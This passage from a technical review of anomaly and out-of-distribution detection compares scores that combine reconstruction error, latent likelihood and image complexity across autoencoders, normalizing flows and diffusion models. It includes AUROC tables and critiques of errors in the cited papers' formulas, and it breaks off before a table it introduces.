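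GPND did less well on Fashion-MNIST, which has small images of clothes in place of digits, with an AUROC of 0.933 at 50% outliers. Pidhorskyi and colleagues also compared GPND, which uses no labels, with ODIN, a detector that needs a classifier trained on labelled inliers. When the inliers were CIFAR-10 and the outliers were four sets of other photographs, GPND's AUROC was between 0.901 and 0.987, and the better version of ODIN reached 0.985 to 0.992. When the inliers were CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, GPND did better than ODIN on three of the four sets.

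### Making the volume factor equal to one

The derivatives are slow to compute. Computing G took Pidhorskyi and colleagues about 20 milliseconds for a single image, or 0.55 milliseconds per image in a large batch, and the decomposition took another 4 milliseconds. GPND also wrongly assumes that x̂ is the point on the surface nearest to x. An ordinary encoder may send x to a different point, and then x − x̂ has a component along the surface, which the derivation ignores.

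*Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Isometric Adversarial Autoencoders* (Almohsen, Keaton and colleagues, 2022), by members of the same group, deals with both problems by changing the training. It trains the decoder to be an isometry, a map that preserves lengths and angles, by drawing a random unit vector v in the code space and penalising (‖Gv‖ − 1)². If the penalty reaches zero for every v, all the singular values of G are 1, so the volume factor is 1 and the detector doesn't have to compute G. A matching penalty pushes the encoder towards projecting each input at right angles onto the surface. The residual is then x − x̂, and its length is the ordinary reconstruction error.

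F1 on MNIST rose from 0.939 to 0.953 at 50% outliers and from 0.983 to 0.984 at 10%. The gain is small, but the method also takes less computation. But an isometry limits what the model can represent. A smooth isometry can roll a flat sheet of codes into a cylinder but cannot wrap it around a sphere. It also carries the density of the codes onto the manifold unchanged. Almohsen and colleagues still train the codes to follow a standard normal distribution, so the training goals conflict when the data form two separate clusters.

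*Beyond the Known* (Asad, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) kept GPND's linearised manifold but changed the network and its training. It reports an F1 of 0.972 at 50% outliers. The gain is larger than the one from the isometry, which again suggests that much of the performance depends on how well the autoencoder learns the manifold.

### A Gaussian residual, tested on tables

The score that Šmídl and colleagues tested on their parabola has the same three parts as GPND's, but it models the residual with a Gaussian of variance σ² instead of a histogram. *GENs* (2020) uses the same product. Šmídl and colleagues assume that the noise is entirely perpendicular to the surface. They argue that this assumption loses little, because noise along the surface only moves a point to another place on it, which the density of the codes can account for.

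Šmídl and colleagues' text gives the volume factor as the product of the squared singular values, but the derivation above gives the product of the singular values themselves. Squaring them in an implementation would count the correction twice. In principle, one could also compute the factor from the encoder's derivatives, since the encoder should undo the decoder on the manifold. Šmídl and colleagues got better results with the decoder's derivatives, which they attribute to the encoder not being an exact inverse.

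They compared the combined score with reconstruction error on ten tabular datasets, including medical records, telescope readings and measurements of yeast proteins. For each of five splits of each dataset, they trained up to 280 autoencoders with different settings. When they used labelled anomalies to pick the model with the best AUROC on the training set, the combined score beat reconstruction error on all ten datasets. Without labels, they picked the model with the lowest reconstruction error when testing reconstruction error, and the model with the highest likelihood when testing the combined score. The combined score then did better on nine of the ten datasets.

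The unlabelled comparison is closer to ordinary use, but it tests how well each score selects a model as well as how well it detects anomalies. Šmídl and colleagues also left out the harder anomalies, which lie where normal data are dense. They doubted that such points should count as anomalies. The results therefore support adding the likelihood term when the outliers are reasonably far from the bulk of the data, in problems with few dimensions compared with images.

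On one of these datasets, with eight measurements for each breast tumour, they tried every possible latent dimension. Reconstruction error performed almost equally well at every dimension, while the combined score did best with four to six and got worse with fewer or more. Too many dimensions probably hurt here, as they did with estimated variances on flat data, because each extra one gives the model more to learn from the same examples.

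### Pairings that leave the volume factor out

Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020) point out in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* that Šmídl's score takes a lot of computation because it requires a singular value decomposition. Many detectors avoid the decomposition by combining reconstruction error with a measure of how unusual the code is, without correcting for the decoder's stretching.

Denouden and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance between the code and the mean code of the training data:

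score(x) = a · D_M(f(x)) + b · reconstruction loss,

where f is the encoder. They set a and b to one over the standard deviation of each term on held-out inliers, so that neither dominates. The Mahalanobis distance does not change if the codes are all stretched by the same matrix, so it needs no correction for a uniform stretch. It does need one when the stretch varies. It also measures everything from a single centre, which for two clusters of equal size lies in the gap between them.

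They trained one autoencoder per MNIST digit for each of ten code sizes. At the code size that suited reconstruction error best, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits, for example from 0.861 to 0.912 for threes and from 0.778 to 0.836 for eights. It barely changed for ones. For fives it fell from 0.920 to 0.802, but that comparison used a code of only two numbers, and other sizes gave a very different result:

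| Code size, digit 5 as inlier | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 8 | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| 32 | 0.807 | 0.944 |
| 256 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| 798 | 0.731 | 0.635 |

A larger code lets the autoencoder copy unfamiliar digits too, so reconstruction error detects them less well. At moderate code sizes, adding the Mahalanobis distance more than makes up for this. With hundreds of features it stops helping, probably because so many variances are hard to estimate. The best combined score, 0.944, is still better than the best score from reconstruction error alone, 0.920, but finding the right code size would require either outliers to test on or luck.

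Abati, Porrello and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Space Autoregression for Novelty Detection*, replace the single Gaussian with a flexible density. A network predicts each number in the code from the numbers before it, as a set of probabilities over 100 bins, and the product of these predictions gives r(u). The authors train it together with the autoencoder by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² − λ log r(u).

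(This λ multiplies the likelihood term during training, so it is not the weight of the distance in the final score.) For the score they rescale each term by its range on a reference set and add the two. They report the AUROC for each term and for the sum:

| Data | Latent NLL | Reconstruction error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one digit as inlier | 0.926 | 0.949 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10, one class as inlier | 0.627 | 0.603 | 0.641 |
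| UCSD Ped2 (surveillance video) | 0.933 | 0.909 | 0.954 |
| ShanghaiTech (surveillance video) | 0.695 | 0.726 | 0.725 |
| DR(eye)VE (where drivers look) | 0.917 | 0.863 | 0.926 |

This is cleaner evidence for combining the two terms than the comparison between GPND and a plain autoencoder, because all three scores in each row come from the same trained model. The sum beats each term alone on four of the five datasets and ties with reconstruction error on ShanghaiTech. The gain varies a lot, though, and on CIFAR-10 the sum is still not a useful detector.

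Leaving out the volume factor also affects training. The encoder can lower −log r(u) by packing the codes closer together, limited only by the need to reconstruct the images. With λ = 100, Abati and colleagues found that a model of sevens reconstructed nearly every seven as one of a few prototypes. If the loss included the volume factor, shrinking all the codes evenly would not lower it, because the decoder would have to stretch them by the same amount. Abati and colleagues see the pressure towards simple codes as an advantage, since it makes the model less able to represent anything unusual. In support, they report that their model's reconstruction error alone reached 0.949 on MNIST, against 0.942 for a denoising autoencoder with the same architecture but no density model.

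*Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2018) introduces DAGMM, which appends the reconstruction error to the code instead of adding the terms. It fits a mixture of Gaussians to the longer vector, training the autoencoder and the mixture together, and uses the NLL under the mixture as the score. Each Gaussian has its own mean and covariance, so the typical reconstruction error can vary between regions of codes, which a fixed λ does not allow. An unusually small error also counts as evidence of an outlier. The mixture still measures density among the codes and has no volume factor, so a decoder that stretches unevenly can distort this score too.

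### The evidence lower bound

A variational autoencoder (VAE) already optimises a combined score. Its encoder returns a normal distribution over codes, q(u|x), instead of a single code. Its decoder returns a normal distribution over inputs with mean g(u) and variance σ². The exact likelihood of x would require an average over all possible codes, which is too expensive to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on log p(x), the evidence lower bound (ELBO). With the sign reversed, the bound is

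−ELBO(x) = E_q‖x − g(u)‖²/(2σ²) + KL(q(u|x) ‖ p(u)) + constant,

where E_q is the average over codes drawn from q, and p(u) is the prior, usually a standard normal distribution. The first term is a distance term with weight 1/(2σ²). The second measures how far the codes for x depart from the prior. If q has means m₁, …, m_d and variances t₁, …, t_d, it equals

½ Σ (m_i² + t_i − log t_i − 1).

The sum of the m_i² is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the mean code under the prior. The logarithms supply the volume factor. To see how, suppose the decoder is roughly linear near the code and stretches the i-th latent axis by s_i. Moving the code by a small amount then changes the output s_i times as much, so where s_i is large the encoder must be precise. Minimising the whole expression over t_i gives

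t_i = σ²/(σ² + s_i²),

which is close to σ²/s_i² when s_i is much larger than σ. Then −½ log t_i is close to log s_i − log σ, and adding these up gives the sum of log s_i in the earlier score. With σ = 0.1, for example, raising s_i from 2 to 20 adds 2.3 to the KL term, which is log 10.

A well-fitted VAE therefore provides all three parts of the score without computing any derivatives of the decoder at test time, provided the encoder has learned the right variances. If the variances are fixed at 1, as in the basic VAE that Šmídl and colleagues describe, the KL term reduces to ½ Σ m_i² and the volume factor disappears. Even a flexible encoder learns its variances only from inliers, so they may be wrong for an outlier. If they are, the bound is loose and −ELBO exceeds the true NLL by an uncontrolled amount.

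The variance σ² sets the balance between the terms. Many implementations use squared error with a variance of 1, which gives the distance a weight of ½, far too low when the residuals are small. Multiplying the KL term by a factor β while keeping the variance at 1 ranks inputs exactly as setting σ² = β would, so tuning β is another way to choose the weight. Another option is to learn σ² during training. The bound is highest when σ² equals the mean squared reconstruction error per input dimension, the nonlinear counterpart of the averaged residual variance in probabilistic PCA.

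*Context-encoding Variational Autoencoder for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2018) scores whole images with the full bound. Škvára and colleagues describe a common alternative for VAE detectors that keeps only the first term, the expected reconstruction error, and so discards both the latent density and the volume factor. They treat the choice between such scores as another setting to tune.

Abati and colleagues compared their model with a VAE of the same architecture, scored by its ELBO. On MNIST, the VAE reached an average AUROC of 0.969, nearly as good as the 0.975 for the sum of their model's two terms and better than either term alone. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 0.586, against 0.641 for the sum. They attribute the difference to the VAE's fixed normal prior, which forces the codes toward the same distribution whatever the data.

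## Normalizing flows that learn a manifold and a density

An autoencoder measures distance from the manifold but needs extra work to give a density. A normalizing flow gives an exact density, but its reconstruction error can't measure that distance because its latent code has as many numbers as the input. Inverting the flow returns every input unchanged, apart from rounding errors, whether it is a photograph, a house number or pure static.

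Measuring distance from the manifold with a flow requires splitting its code into d numbers u, which give the position on the manifold, and D − d numbers v, which describe departures from it. Ordinary training does not favor one split over another. If the code follows a standard normal distribution, rotating it mixes u with v without changing any image's likelihood. Brehmer and Cranmer therefore describe a standard flow as representing only regions of higher and lower density, not a manifold.

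A simple remedy, used in the earlier pseudo-invertible encoder, is to give v a very narrow density, so that training favors putting only small departures from the manifold there. But a single scaling layer can shrink any part of the code to fit the narrow density, so the model can fit equally well with the wrong directions in v. On artificial faces that varied in only two latent variables, Brehmer and Cranmer measured a mean reconstruction error of 5,539 for the encoder and 332 for their own model.

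### Four ways to add a manifold

Brehmer and Cranmer's M-flow uses an ordinary flow T in D dimensions to map an input to coordinates (u, v), and defines the manifold as the points where v is zero. The encoder applies T and discards v, and the decoder is g(u) = T⁻¹(u, 0). A smaller flow models the density of u.

Maximising the on-manifold likelihood would not find the right manifold. Brehmer and Cranmer show this with data on the vertical axis of a plane, normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The model's manifold is a line at an angle α to the horizontal axis, and the data projected onto it have standard deviation sin α. As the line turns towards the horizontal, the projected data concentrate near one point, where the model's density can grow without limit. Adding λ times the squared reconstruction error to the loss does not prevent this, because that term averages λ cos² α, which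 never exceeds λ, while the average negative log-likelihood falls without limit, like log sin α.

Real data scatter around their manifold, so the loss stays finite and the outcome depends on λ. Suppose the data in this example also scatter horizontally by σ = 0.01. Compared with the correct line, the horizontal line then lowers the NLL by log 100, or 4.6, and raises the distance term by about λ, so it has the lower total loss whenever λ is below about 4.6. The weight derived from the noise variance, 1/(2σ²), would be 5,000.

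Brehmer and Cranmer avoid the problem by training in two phases. One adjusts T to reduce reconstruction error, and the other adjusts only the smaller flow to raise the likelihood of the codes. The volume factor depends only on T, so it is constant during the likelihood phase and training never has to compute it.

Brehmer and Cranmer tested OOD detection on a curved surface in three dimensions. The outliers came from the same distribution as the inliers, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each coordinate. For each model, they reported the larger of the AUROCs from the likelihood and the reconstruction error. The M-flow reached 0.986 with the better of two training schedules, while an ordinary flow reached 0.990 with its likelihood alone. These outliers differ from inliers mainly in their distance from the surface, and in three dimensions an ordinary flow can learn the ambient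 density well enough to detect that difference. The test gives no evidence about how well a sum of likelihood and reconstruction error would work, because they never added the two.

In *Denoising Normalizing Flow*, Horvat and Pfister (2021) return to the narrow density but add noise to the training data. The noise inflates the manifold to fill the space, so an ordinary flow can fit it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain that the first d latent coordinates are meant to be insensitive to this noise, and the other D − d are meant to absorb it. Horvat and Pfister train everything with a single loss function, without alternating phases. In their abstract, they report results on low-dimensional representations and generated images and do not mention OOD detection.

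*Rectangular Flows for Manifold Learning* (Caterini, Pleiss and colleagues, 2021) keeps the M-flow's structure but puts the volume factor back into training. Without this factor, the decoder may stretch the manifold so unevenly that the smaller flow has trouble learning the density of the codes. On data spread unevenly around a circle, two-phase training usually recovered the circle but not the density along it, while joint training usually recovered both.

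The difficulty is the cost of differentiating log det GᵀG, where G is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder. For a parameter θ, the derivative is the trace of (GᵀG)⁻¹ ∂(GᵀG)/∂θ. Caterini and colleagues estimate it by drawing a random vector ε with mean zero and identity covariance and computing

εᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ (∂(GᵀG)/∂θ) ε,

which equals the trace on average. They obtain (GᵀG)⁻¹ε with an iterative solver that needs only products of GᵀG with vectors, so they never build the matrix. One pass through MNIST still took 1,710 seconds with this estimate and 2,400 seconds with the exact derivative, compared with 213 seconds for two-phase training.

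For OOD detection, Caterini and colleagues tested likelihood and reconstruction error separately. An ordinary flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gives MNIST digits a higher likelihood than clothes. Their flows corrected this, and a single threshold on the on-manifold likelihood reached an accuracy of 91% with the exact derivative and 96% with two-phase training. With MNIST as the training data, the accuracies were 92% and 98%. Because two-phase training did better both times, the improvement over an ordinary flow seems to come from the low-dimensional manifold, not from joint training. Neither kind of training worked well for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

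Reconstruction error, by contrast, was lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST whichever dataset the flow was trained on. For a flow trained on MNIST, adding the two scores would therefore combine a likelihood that ranks the images correctly with a reconstruction error that ranks them in reverse. Caterini and colleagues suspect that the architecture causes the lower error on Fashion-MNIST, since it occurred with both kinds of training.

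Ross and Cresswell (2021), in *Tractable Density Estimation on Learned Manifolds with Conformal Embedding Flows*, make the volume factor easy to compute by building the decoder from conformal maps, which preserve angles and stretch all directions at a point equally. Then GᵀG = c(u)²I for some positive number c(u), and the log of the volume factor is d log c(u). The stretch factors of successive layers multiply. This constraint is less strict than that of Almohsen and colleagues, whose isometric decoder has c(u) = 1 everywhere.

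Requiring the map to be conformal is still a strong restriction. In more than two dimensions, conformal maps between spaces of equal dimension consist only of translations, rotations, reflections, scalings and inversions. On MNIST, the jointly trained conformal flow had a reconstruction error of 0.0032, compared with 0.0005 for an M-flow. Ross and Cresswell train on the NLL plus a weighted squared reconstruction error, which has the same form as the combined score, but they evaluate only reconstruction and the quality of generated images.

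### A flow with a combined score

Razavi and colleagues use the sum as a detector. Their method exists in two versions, from 2023 and 2025, and the description here follows the later one unless it says otherwise. They take a single Glow, treat the first d numbers of its code as u and the rest as v, and give both a standard normal density. To reconstruct an image x, they compute its code (u, v), replace v with zeros and invert the flow:

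x̂ = T⁻¹(u, 0).

Training minimises the NLL plus a penalty on the difference between x and x̂. Only the penalty distinguishes u from v. It pushes the flow to keep in u the information needed to rebuild the training images, and to leave in v the information that can be discarded with little reconstruction error.

Razavi and colleagues also tried adding a smaller flow for u, as in the M-flow. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, this reduced the mean squared reconstruction error from 0.02 to 0.01 but did not improve the likelihood, which stayed at about 3.52 bits per dimension. It also raised the number of parameters from 44 million to 59 million, and they chose the single flow.

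The penalty is an average over the D pixel values of either the squared error or the Huber function. For an error e and a threshold δ, the Huber function is

H(e) = ½e² if |e| < δ, and δ(|e| − ½δ) otherwise.

The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With δ = 0.1, an error of 0.5 adds 0.045 to the total, whereas ½e² would add 0.125, so a few badly reconstructed pixels have less influence.

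In one passage, Razavi and colleagues describe the Huber function backwards, as a linear penalty on small deviations and a quadratic one on large deviations. They use this description to explain why the function did better when a flow trained on MNIST had to reject grey-scale house numbers, so that explanation cannot be right. The experiment is also limited, because they set the threshold at the highest score of any MNIST test image, so a single odd digit could determine the result, and they show the missed images without giving an error rate.

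### The complexity term

The full score includes a third term, from Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They attribute the likelihood paradox to image complexity, which influences likelihood too strongly, so that simple images get higher likelihoods. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a supporting experiment that creates progressively simpler images by starting from random noise, averaging neighbouring pixels over larger and larger blocks, and enlarging each result to the original size.

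Serrà and colleagues measure complexity by compressing the image with a standard lossless compressor. If the compressed file has L(x) bits, the corrected score in bits per dimension is

NLL(x)/(D log 2) − L(x)/D.

This difference amounts to a likelihood ratio. A compressor that encodes an image in L bits implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^(−L), so the difference compares a general-purpose model of images with the trained one. An image scores high if the ratio of the compressor's probability to the flow's is larger than for other images. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* later applied a complexity correction to diffusion models.

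In the 2018 Glow experiment, the average NLL of the house numbers was 1.075 bits per dimension lower than that of the CIFAR-10 images. The correction reverses the order of the averages if the house numbers compress to a size more than 1.075 bits per dimension smaller than the CIFAR-10 images. It can also make detection worse when the inliers are simple and the outliers are complex, because it subtracts more bits from the outliers' scores and so makes them look more ordinary.

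### Checking the equations

Razavi and colleagues' final score is

score(x) = NLL(x) + λ × penalty(x, x̂) − L(x)/D,

with a λ based on the variance of the penalty. Three points in the printed formulas need care.

The sign of the log-determinant appears to be wrong. The paper gives the NLL as −log p(u) − log p(v) + log |det J|, where J contains the derivatives of the map from image to code. By the change-of-variables formula, which the paper states with the correct sign, the last term should be −log |det J|. With the printed sign, the flow could lower its loss without limit by shrinking all codes towards zero. A flow trained that way would not have reached a sensible likelihood on CelebA, so the error is probably only in the text.

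The units do not match either. The compressed size is in bits per dimension, but the NLL is defined for the whole image. An NLL of 3.52 bits per dimension is about 7,500 nats for a small colour image, and subtracting a number below 10 would barely change it. The complexity term has a large effect in the results, so the code presumably uses bits per dimension for both.

The last issue is in the design of the score, which counts departures from the manifold twice. The NLL here is ambient, so it already includes them through the density of v, and the penalty adds them again. In the earlier example of a line in the plane, a perfect linear flow gives the point (0, 0.5) the code u = 0, v = 5. The density of v contributes 12.5 to the NLL, and the weighted distance adds another 12.5.

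The penalty can add more than this second copy when the flow is curved or inaccurate. An outlier may have an ordinary v and still reconstruct badly, because the inverse flow stretches v more around that image than around inliers. The determinant term changes only with the logarithm of this stretch, while a squared penalty grows with its square.

### Results on colour images

Razavi and colleagues trained flows on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and tested each against five other image collections, including the bedrooms from LSUN, a large scene-photograph dataset. They resized all the colour images to 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives AUROCs for the squared penalty, with manifold dimensions at which the root-mean-square reconstruction error is about 0.1.

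| Inliers (d) | Outliers | Glow's NLL | NLL + distance | NLL − complexity | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (10) | MNIST | 0.662 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 0.863 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.408 | 0.938 |
| | LSUN | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.647 | 0.981 |
| | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.423 | 0.978 |
| | average | 0.902 | 0.986 | 0.696 | 0.979 |
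| CIFAR-10 (100) | MNIST | 0.002 | 0.331 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 0.016 | 0.455 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| | SVHN | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.860 | 0.831 |
| | LSUN | 0.541 | 0.506 | 0.779 | 0.785 |
| | CelebA | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.558 | 0.558 |
| | average | 0.220 | 0.369 | 0.839 | 0.835 |
| CelebA (50) | MNIST | 0.000 | 0.876 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | SVHN | 0.061 | 0.194 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
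| | CIFAR-10 | 0.700 | 0.814 | 0.655 | 0.841 |
| | LSUN | 0.698 | 0.829 | 0.871 | 0.953 |
| | average | 0.294 | 0.701 | 0.892 | 0.942 |

For the flow trained on CelebA, the table matches AUROCs to datasets as in the first version, not the 2025 version. The first version gives Glow an AUROC of 0.700 on CIFAR-10, 0.698 on LSUN and 0.061 on SVHN. The 2025 version has the same three numbers next to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and LSUN, and the values for the complexity correction have shifted in the same way. The first version is probably right, because the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 also did very badly on SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.057. In the 2025 version, the distance term appears to lower the AUROC for SVHN from 0.700 to 0.194. With the first version's order, it raises the AUROC from 0.061 to 0.194, which is still much worse than guessing. The averages are the same in both versions.

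### What each term contributed

Adding the distance improved on Glow's NLL in ten of the fifteen pairs, and the largest drop was 0.035. Most of the gain came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which look nothing like colour photographs. The distance made no difference for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the standard example of the likelihood paradox. SVHN's house numbers lie so close to the manifold the flow learned from CIFAR-10 that the penalty does not separate them.

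This comparison does not isolate the effect of the score, because only the combined method trains with the penalty, which also changes the likelihood. Razavi and colleagues give no results for reconstruction error alone, so it is unclear whether adding the likelihood to the distance helped. The likelihood could have hurt detection in pairs where Glow's AUROC is close to zero.

The complexity term accounts for nearly all of the success on CIFAR-10. The NLL with the complexity correction has an average AUROC of 0.839, and adding the distance and its training gives 0.835. With SVHN as the outliers, the addition lowers the AUROC from 0.860 to 0.831. The distance is more useful where the complexity correction does harm. When the inliers are house numbers and the outliers are the more complex CIFAR-10 images, the correction lowers Glow's AUROC from 0.990 to 0.408. The full score raises it to 0.938,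 and the sum without the complexity term reaches 0.989. Over all fifteen pairs, the full score averages 0.919, the complexity correction without distance 0.809, and the sum without complexity 0.685. The full score is therefore the safest choice among these when the type of outlier is not known in advance.

The 2023 version makes it possible to estimate what compressed size achieves without any model. A score that depends only on the image gives mirrored results when inliers and outliers swap roles, so the two AUROCs have to add up to 1. In that version, the full score does almost exactly this:

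| Pair | First set as inliers | Second set as inliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.079 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| SVHN and CelebA | 0.051 | 0.950 | 1.001 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.559 | 0.442 | 1.001 |

The values also hardly change with the manifold dimension or the type of penalty. The complexity term must have outweighed the rest of the score, which would happen if, for example, the compressed size had not been divided by D.

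These numbers are therefore a baseline for compressed size alone, which averages about 0.83 with CIFAR-10 as the inliers, 0.81 with CelebA and 0.44 with SVHN. The later full score reaches 0.835, 0.942 and 0.979 respectively, so the flow and the distance add a great deal for CelebA and SVHN but almost nothing for CIFAR-10. When CIFAR-10 is tested against SVHN, compressed size alone reaches 0.921, which is better than both the corrected likelihood and the full score.

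### The effect of manifold dimension

Razavi and colleagues also trained flows with larger manifolds, which reduced the root-mean-square reconstruction error to about 0.02. The table gives AUROCs for both penalties, averaged over the five sets of outliers.

| Inliers | d | NLL + distance, squared | NLL + distance, Huber | All three, squared | All three, Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 0.986 | 0.970 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
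| SVHN | 500 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.369 | 0.450 | 0.835 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.559 | 0.584 | 0.800 | 0.837 |
| CelebA | 50 | 0.701 | 0.741 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| CelebA | 1,000 | 0.675 | 0.741 | 0.898 | 0.902 |

The Huber penalty gives a higher average for the full score in all six rows, though often by very little. Its average of 0.741 for CelebA with d = 1,000 may be too high, because it includes an AUROC of 0.976 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, where the squared penalty gives 0.665.

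Razavi and colleagues describe their results as robust to the distance level, which is true of most averages for the full score but not of the sum without the complexity correction. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and the squared penalty, going from 100 to 1,000 dimensions raises that sum's AUROC from 0.331 to 0.884 for MNIST and from 0.455 to 0.758 for Fashion-MNIST, but leaves it at about 0.055 for SVHN. The same change lowers the full score's AUROC for SVHN from 0.831 to 0.702, which is much worse than the complexity correction alone.

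In the 2023 version, a larger dimension had the opposite effect. These are its AUROCs for NLL plus distance, with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and the squared penalty:

| d | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | LSUN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.930 | 0.857 | 0.119 | 0.540 | 0.688 |
| 50 | 0.359 | 0.317 | 0.067 | 0.530 | 0.547 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.523 | 0.488 |
| 500 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.046 | 0.542 | 0.500 |
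| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.054 | 0.543 | 0.487 |

The difference probably comes from the weight on the penalty, which was a constant factor in the earlier version. As d grows, the flow reconstructs everything better and the penalty shrinks, so with a constant factor the score approaches Glow's NLL. By d = 1,000 the AUROCs are nearly the same as Glow's. The later version ties λ to the variance of the penalty, so the weight rises as the errors shrink and the distance still affects the score. The Huber penalty had even less effect in the earlier version, with an AUROC of only 0.008 for MNIST at d = 10, presumably because its values are smaller and the constant factor did not make up for that.

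So the best dimension depends on the weight, and studying one while holding the other fixed can be misleading. Choosing d by a target reconstruction error requires no outliers, but the target must still be chosen, and the better of the two targets differs between datasets. With all three terms and the squared penalty, the smaller target works better on SVHN, while the larger one works better on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

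### Tuning and running time

In the captions of the result tables, Razavi and colleagues describe the combined method's results as its "best performance", without saying which runs or settings they compared. If they picked the best AUROC on the test outliers, the results are too optimistic for a detector that has to work without examples of outliers. The baselines may not have had the same advantage, since the captions use the phrase only for the new method and the baseline values are nearly all identical in the two versions. The 2023 version also plots AUROC against both d and the Huber threshold δ, so they knew before the revision how these settings affected performance on the test outliers.

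This kind of selection matters most when differences are small. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the gap between AUROCs of 0.835 and 0.842 is too small to favour one penalty, especially without error bars. Selection is much less likely to explain the rise from 0.696 to 0.979 on SVHN.

The distance term makes scoring slower because the flow has to run backwards to produce the reconstruction. Razavi and colleagues averaged the inference time over five runs:

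| Score | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| NLL − complexity | 1.44 |
| NLL + distance | 2.20 |
| Likelihood ratio with a trained background model | 2.30 |
| All three terms | 2.55 |

Compression takes about 0.35 ms, based on the difference in time between the full score and the sum without complexity. That leaves about 1.1 ms for one pass through Glow, so adding the distance roughly doubles the time needed to compute the likelihood. The likelihood ratio takes about as long as the combined scores and also needs a separate flow trained on perturbed images. Its average AUROC was 0.917 with SVHN as the inliers, but 0.225 with CIFAR-10 and 0.250 with CelebA.

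## Scores from diffusion models and network features

A diffusion model is trained to estimate clean examples from copies with Gaussian noise of many strengths added. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps. The same network can provide both a reconstruction error and a likelihood, and nobody has to choose the manifold's dimension beforehand.

### Reconstruction error and likelihood from one denoiser

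Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation η to an input x, and let x̂_η be the network's estimate of the clean input. The reconstruction error at this noise level is ‖x − x̂_η‖², averaged over random draws of the noise. (Many models also shrink the input as they add noise, but this does not change the argument.)

There are two ways to get a likelihood. One is a variational bound like that of a variational autoencoder. With many small noise steps it becomes

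−log p(x) ≤ ∫ E‖x − x̂_η‖²/η² d(log η) + constant,

and the two sides are equal if the denoiser is perfect. The other is the probability-flow equation, which moves x to noise along a smooth path without any randomness. At noise level η the point moves with velocity v = (x − x̂)/η, where x̂ is the network's estimate from the point's current position. This turns the model into a continuous normalizing flow with

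log p(x) = log q(x_end) + ∫ (div v) dη.

Here q is the density of the noise and x_end is the end of the path. The divergence, div v, measures how fast neighbouring paths spread apart, and its integral replaces the log-determinant of an ordinary flow.

In a diffusion model, the variational bound on the likelihood is a weighted sum of reconstruction errors over all noise levels, so the likelihood and distance terms are much more closely related than in an autoencoder with a separate density model.

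### How the noise level changes what counts as distance

The earlier line in the plane makes this concrete. Its data have a standard deviation of 2 along the horizontal axis and 0.1 across it. For Gaussian data, the best denoiser multiplies each noisy coordinate by v/(v + η²), where v is now the variance of the data in that coordinate. A coordinate with value y then adds

y²η⁴/(v + η²)²

to the squared error, plus an amount that is the same for every input. The table leaves out that constant amount.

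| Point | Error at η = 0.3 | Error at η = 10 | Weighted total over all η |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1), an ordinary inlier | 0.010 | 3.71 | 1.0 |
| (0, 0.5), off the line | 0.203 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| (6, 0), far along the line | 0.017 | 33.3 | 4.5 |

At η = 0.3 the noise is large compared with the scatter around the line but small compared with the spread along it. The denoiser moves points back to the line and leaves their position along it almost unchanged, so the error measures distance from the manifold. At η = 10 the noise hides both coordinates, and the denoiser returns roughly the mean of the data. The error is then roughly the squared distance from the mean, which is smaller for the point off the line than for the inlier.

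The last column divides each error by η² and integrates over log η. This gives exactly y²/(2v) for each coordinate, so the totals are the combined scores from the flat case. Adding a reconstruction error to a diffusion model's likelihood therefore counts some noise levels twice. Adding the error could still improve detection, especially when the denoiser is inaccurate away from the training data.

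### Reconstruction from many noise levels

The size of an autoencoder's code is fixed before training. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) avoids having to choose a size by treating noise as an adjustable bottleneck. Noise removes information from an input much as a short code does, but a single trained model can work with any amount of noise.

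One diffusion-based method adds noise to each image at 100 levels and denoises each version in steps, which takes 5,050 network evaluations per image. It compares each reconstruction with the original using mean squared error and LPIPS, a perceptual distance between the two images' features in the image classifier AlexNet. It converts each of the 200 resulting measurements to a z-score, using that measurement's mean and standard deviation on held-out inliers, and averages the z-scores into a final score with no likelihood term.

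The table gives AUROCs for five of their fifteen pairs. The third row shows the autoencoder score of Denouden and colleagues, which adds a Mahalanobis distance between latent codes.

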